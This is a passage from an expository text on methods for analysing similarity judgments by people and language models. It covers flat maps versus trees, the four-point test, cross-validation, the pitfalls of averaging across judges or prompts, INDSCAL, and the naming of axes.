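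Evidence on models newer than GPT-3, which dates from 2020, is mixed. The test of 77 models by Studdiford and colleagues used only one task. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed Llama 3 70B some worked examples, then had it name things from descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite". They measured the similarities between its hidden states for a set of concepts and checked whether these changed with the examples. The similarities after 120 examples correlated at 0.80 with those after one example and at 0.97 with those after 24. The model's internal arrangement of concepts was therefore stable across examples, but the task was always the same. Chlapanis and colleagues compared tasks and found that models from 2026 matched people much better when rating words than when listing what came to mind.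 A model could have a stable internal arrangement and still use different parts of it for different tasks.

*Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models* describes a test in which people see three randomly chosen words and pick the two most related. Most of the pairs are only weakly related, and Goodman's objection suggests that judgments should be most arbitrary when items have little in common. Yet people tend to agree, and GPT-4 predicts their choices very well, even better than it does for sets of highly similar items. People and GPT-4 evidently share many default assumptions about which kinds of similarity matter, so the long distances on a map can be informative as well as the short ones. But agreement with people on one question does not show that GPT-4 would arrange the words the same way when asked a different one.

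### A family tree on a flat map

A map can also fit well when the judgments form a tree. Suppose a grandmother has two daughters, one with children Ben and Bea and the other with children Cal and Cora. If we count parent–child links, siblings are 2 apart and cousins are 4 apart.

No flat map has these distances. Cal and Cora would each have to be 4 units from both Ben and Bea. Only two points on a plane satisfy this, one on each side of the line between Ben and Bea, and they are 7.7 units apart instead of 2.

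Nonmetric scaling hides the problem. Suppose the map places the four cousins at the corners of a rectangle, with siblings 2 units apart along the short sides and the long sides 4 units long. Ben is then 4 units from Cal but 4.47 from Cora, although he is equally related to both. Every sibling distance is shorter than every cousin distance, so the stress is zero if the program may assign different distances to pairs with equal dissimilarities. If it must assign them equal distances, the stress is 5.3%, which is close to what Kruskal called good.

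Three dimensions would reproduce the four cousins' distances exactly, but larger trees need many more. If Ben, Bea, Cal and Cora each have two children, the distances among those eight children need seven dimensions. A researcher who saw the fit improve with each added dimension might wrongly conclude that the model was using seven attributes rather than a family tree.

### Telling trees from spaces

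In a tree, the distance between two items is the total length of the branches between them. For any four items, we can test whether their dissimilarities could come from a tree by dividing the items into two pairs in each of the three possible ways and adding the dissimilarities within the pairs. In a tree, the two largest sums are equal. Here are the sums for the four cousins and for the corners of a square with sides of length 1:

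| How we pair them | Cousins | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Siblings, or ends of two opposite sides | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Cousins, or ends of the other two sides | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Cousins the other way, or opposite corners | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83 |

The cousins pass the test and the square fails it. The ratings don't need a true zero, because adding a constant to every dissimilarity raises all three sums equally. But differences between ratings must be meaningful, so rankings alone are not enough.

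In 1982, Sandra Pruzansky, Amos Tversky and Douglas Carroll generated artificial data from trees and from flat maps, then fitted both a tree and a map to each data set. The kind of model that had generated the data fitted better at every level of noise. They also found that the distribution of distances helps to distinguish the two. Among the eight children in the larger family, 16 of the 28 pairs are second cousins, the greatest possible distance apart, whereas on a typical flat map only a few pairs are nearly as far apart as the farthest pair. When they applied both models to about 20 published data sets, one model fitted clearly better than the other in most cases. Trees tended to fit better for concepts and maps for perceptual items, much as Tversky and Hutchinson later found.

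Shepard and Phipps Arabie developed an alternative to maps, a cluster model in which items can belong to several clusters and the similarity of two items is the total weight of the clusters they share. Carroll and Arabie (1980), in *Multidimensional Scaling*, define scaling broadly enough to include trees and clusters, and describe hybrids that combine them with a map. A hybrid could suit a language model that sorts words into categories and also rates the words in each category on a scale such as size.

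A scaling program will return a map for any data, and a clustering program will return a tree, so comparing them fairly requires cross-validation. The researcher holds out the same judgments when fitting a map, a tree and a cluster model, then scores all three by the same measure, such as the percentage of held-out triplets they predict correctly. The researcher must not use the held-out judgments to choose the number of dimensions or clusters.

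A flat map and a tree are well matched for this purpose because each has 2n − 3 adjustable numbers for n items, or 37 for 20 items, although the tree-fitting program also chooses how the branches join. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) chose the number of dimensions by cross-validation and tested the result on held-out odd-one-out choices. As a further check, it compared its predictions for 48 objects with separate human ratings.

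A very simple cluster model can predict choices almost as well as a map. Suresh and colleagues' three-dimensional map of GPT-3's choices predicted 78% of its held-out choices. A cluster model could use only whether each item is an animal or a tool. In about 52% of random triplets, exactly one of the two options belongs to the same category as the target. If GPT-3 always chose that option, the cluster model would predict all of these choices and half of the rest by guessing, or 76% in total. The map's 78% would then be very weak evidence that GPT-3 arranges the items in a space.

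### Averages that match nobody

Researchers usually average similarity judgments to reduce noise. Ashby, Maddox and Lee warn in *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* (1994) that averaging also changes the structure of the data. Averaged judgments will probably fit a spatial model well even if no individual's judgments do.

Suppose three people judge how far apart A, B and C are. Each person rates two of the pairs 1 and the remaining pair 7, but each gives the 7 to a different pair. No individual's numbers can be distances, because 7 is more than 1 + 1. The average is 3 for every pair, which fits an equilateral triangle exactly.

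The same thing can happen when a researcher averages over prompts. Suppose that a model divides four words into two groups, and that the dividing line depends on the wording of the question:

| Wording | One group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freezing | Cool, warm, hot |
| 2 | Freezing, cool | Warm, hot |
| 3 | Freezing, cool, warm | Hot |

If words in the same group have a dissimilarity of 0 and words in different groups 1, the average dissimilarity is ⅓ for neighbouring words, ⅔ for words two steps apart, and 1 for "freezing" and "hot". Scaling then puts the words on a straight line with equal gaps and zero stress, even though the model only made two-way distinctions. The model's answers determine the order of the words, but the gaps are equal because of the wordings the researcher chose.

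Averaging over personas can create structure in the same way. Rozen and colleagues obtained their clearest circle of values by assigning the model different values in different runs, so the circle describes the whole set of roles. Repeated samples from a single prompt may also combine several patterns. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* argues that cycles in a model's choices can arise when it switches between several rankings that are each consistent. When asked which person a runaway car should sacrifice, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Cycles remained when the researchers held the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

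A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. For the sacrifice dilemmas, the method estimated 1.0 rankings for Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The estimate of 4.9 is doubtful because the method became less reliable in simulations with five rankings. These results concern preferences, but similarity judgments could also be mixtures.

Choice probabilities help distinguish a mixture of rankings from the switching between respects that Goldstone and colleagues found. Any consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so in a mixture of such rankings the probabilities of the three choices add up to at most 2. If a model makes each choice 90% of the time, the total is 2.7, which no such mixture can produce, so the respects must be changing with the options.

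### Keeping the judges separate

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by checking whether the judges agree before averaging their judgments. With a language model, each wording, persona or sample can count as a judge. *Avoiding the dangers of averaging across subjects when using multidimensional scaling* (Lee and Pope, 2003) presents a Bayesian method that rejects a map of averaged data if many of the judges seem to use different configurations or their judgments are very noisy. Another approach is to group judges with similar patterns of answers. The Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* describes a study that did this with people who used two eyewitnesses' testimony to decide which of three suspects was guilty.

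If the judges use the same dimensions but weight them differently, individual-differences scaling (INDSCAL), which Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang introduced in 1970, can represent them all. It fits one shared map and gives each judge k a weight w for every dimension r:

dₖ(i, j) = √( Σ wₖᵣ (xᵢᵣ − xⱼᵣ)² )

where the x are coordinates on the shared map. Suppose that an orange is at (0, 0), a tennis ball at (2, 0) and a watermelon at (0, 2), with kind on the first axis and size on the second. One prompt gives kind a weight of 1 and size a weight of 0.25, and another prompt reverses the weights:

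| Pair | Prompt favouring kind | Prompt favouring size | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, tennis ball | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Orange, watermelon | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Averaging makes the orange equally similar to both, which is wrong for each prompt. INDSCAL keeps the two patterns separate and shows how they are related.

INDSCAL still assumes that every judge uses the same map and that each judge's weights on the map's dimensions stay fixed. It cannot represent students who switch dimensions from one choice to the next, or a prompt that makes a model organize the items as a tree. To test whether prompts share a map, a researcher can compare how well INDSCAL and a separate map for each prompt predict held-out judgments. If the separate maps predict much better, the prompts differ in more than their weights.

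### Naming the axes

A researcher can rotate the axes of an ordinary Euclidean map freely and then look for names that fit. With enough candidate names, one will usually seem to fit quite well. Suppose a flat map shows 20 items, and the researcher has ratings of them on 20 attributes unrelated to the map or to each other. For a single attribute, the best-matching direction typically has a correlation of only about 0.28. If the researcher tries all 20 attributes and keeps the best, the correlation will be 0.57 or more about half the time. A name such as "danger" or "usefulness" could easily come from this kind of search.

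INDSCAL removes some of this freedom. When judges weight the dimensions differently, rotating the shared map changes the distances it predicts for each judge, so the data determine the axes as well as the points. The researcher still has to name the axes, and can rotate them freely if all the judges use the same weights.

Choosing the attributes in advance further limits a researcher's freedom in interpreting the map. Marjieh and colleagues took numerical size and edit distance from existing theories, and Studdiford and colleagues used objects whose kind and size were already known, so neither group had to invent a name for a pattern after seeing it. No one knows the right dimensions for moral values or political claims, but a researcher can write down a few candidate attributes and have other people rate the items on them before scaling the model's judgments.

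A researcher who names an axis only after seeing the map can test the name on new items. Carroll and Arabie describe a program, KYST, that holds some points at fixed coordinates while it places the others. Someone who thinks an axis represents danger could predict where "wasp" and "pillow" will fall along it before collecting the model's judgments about them, then use KYST to place them among the existing points. They could also predict that asking the model to compare items by danger will increase the weight of that axis in INDSCAL more than the weight of any other.
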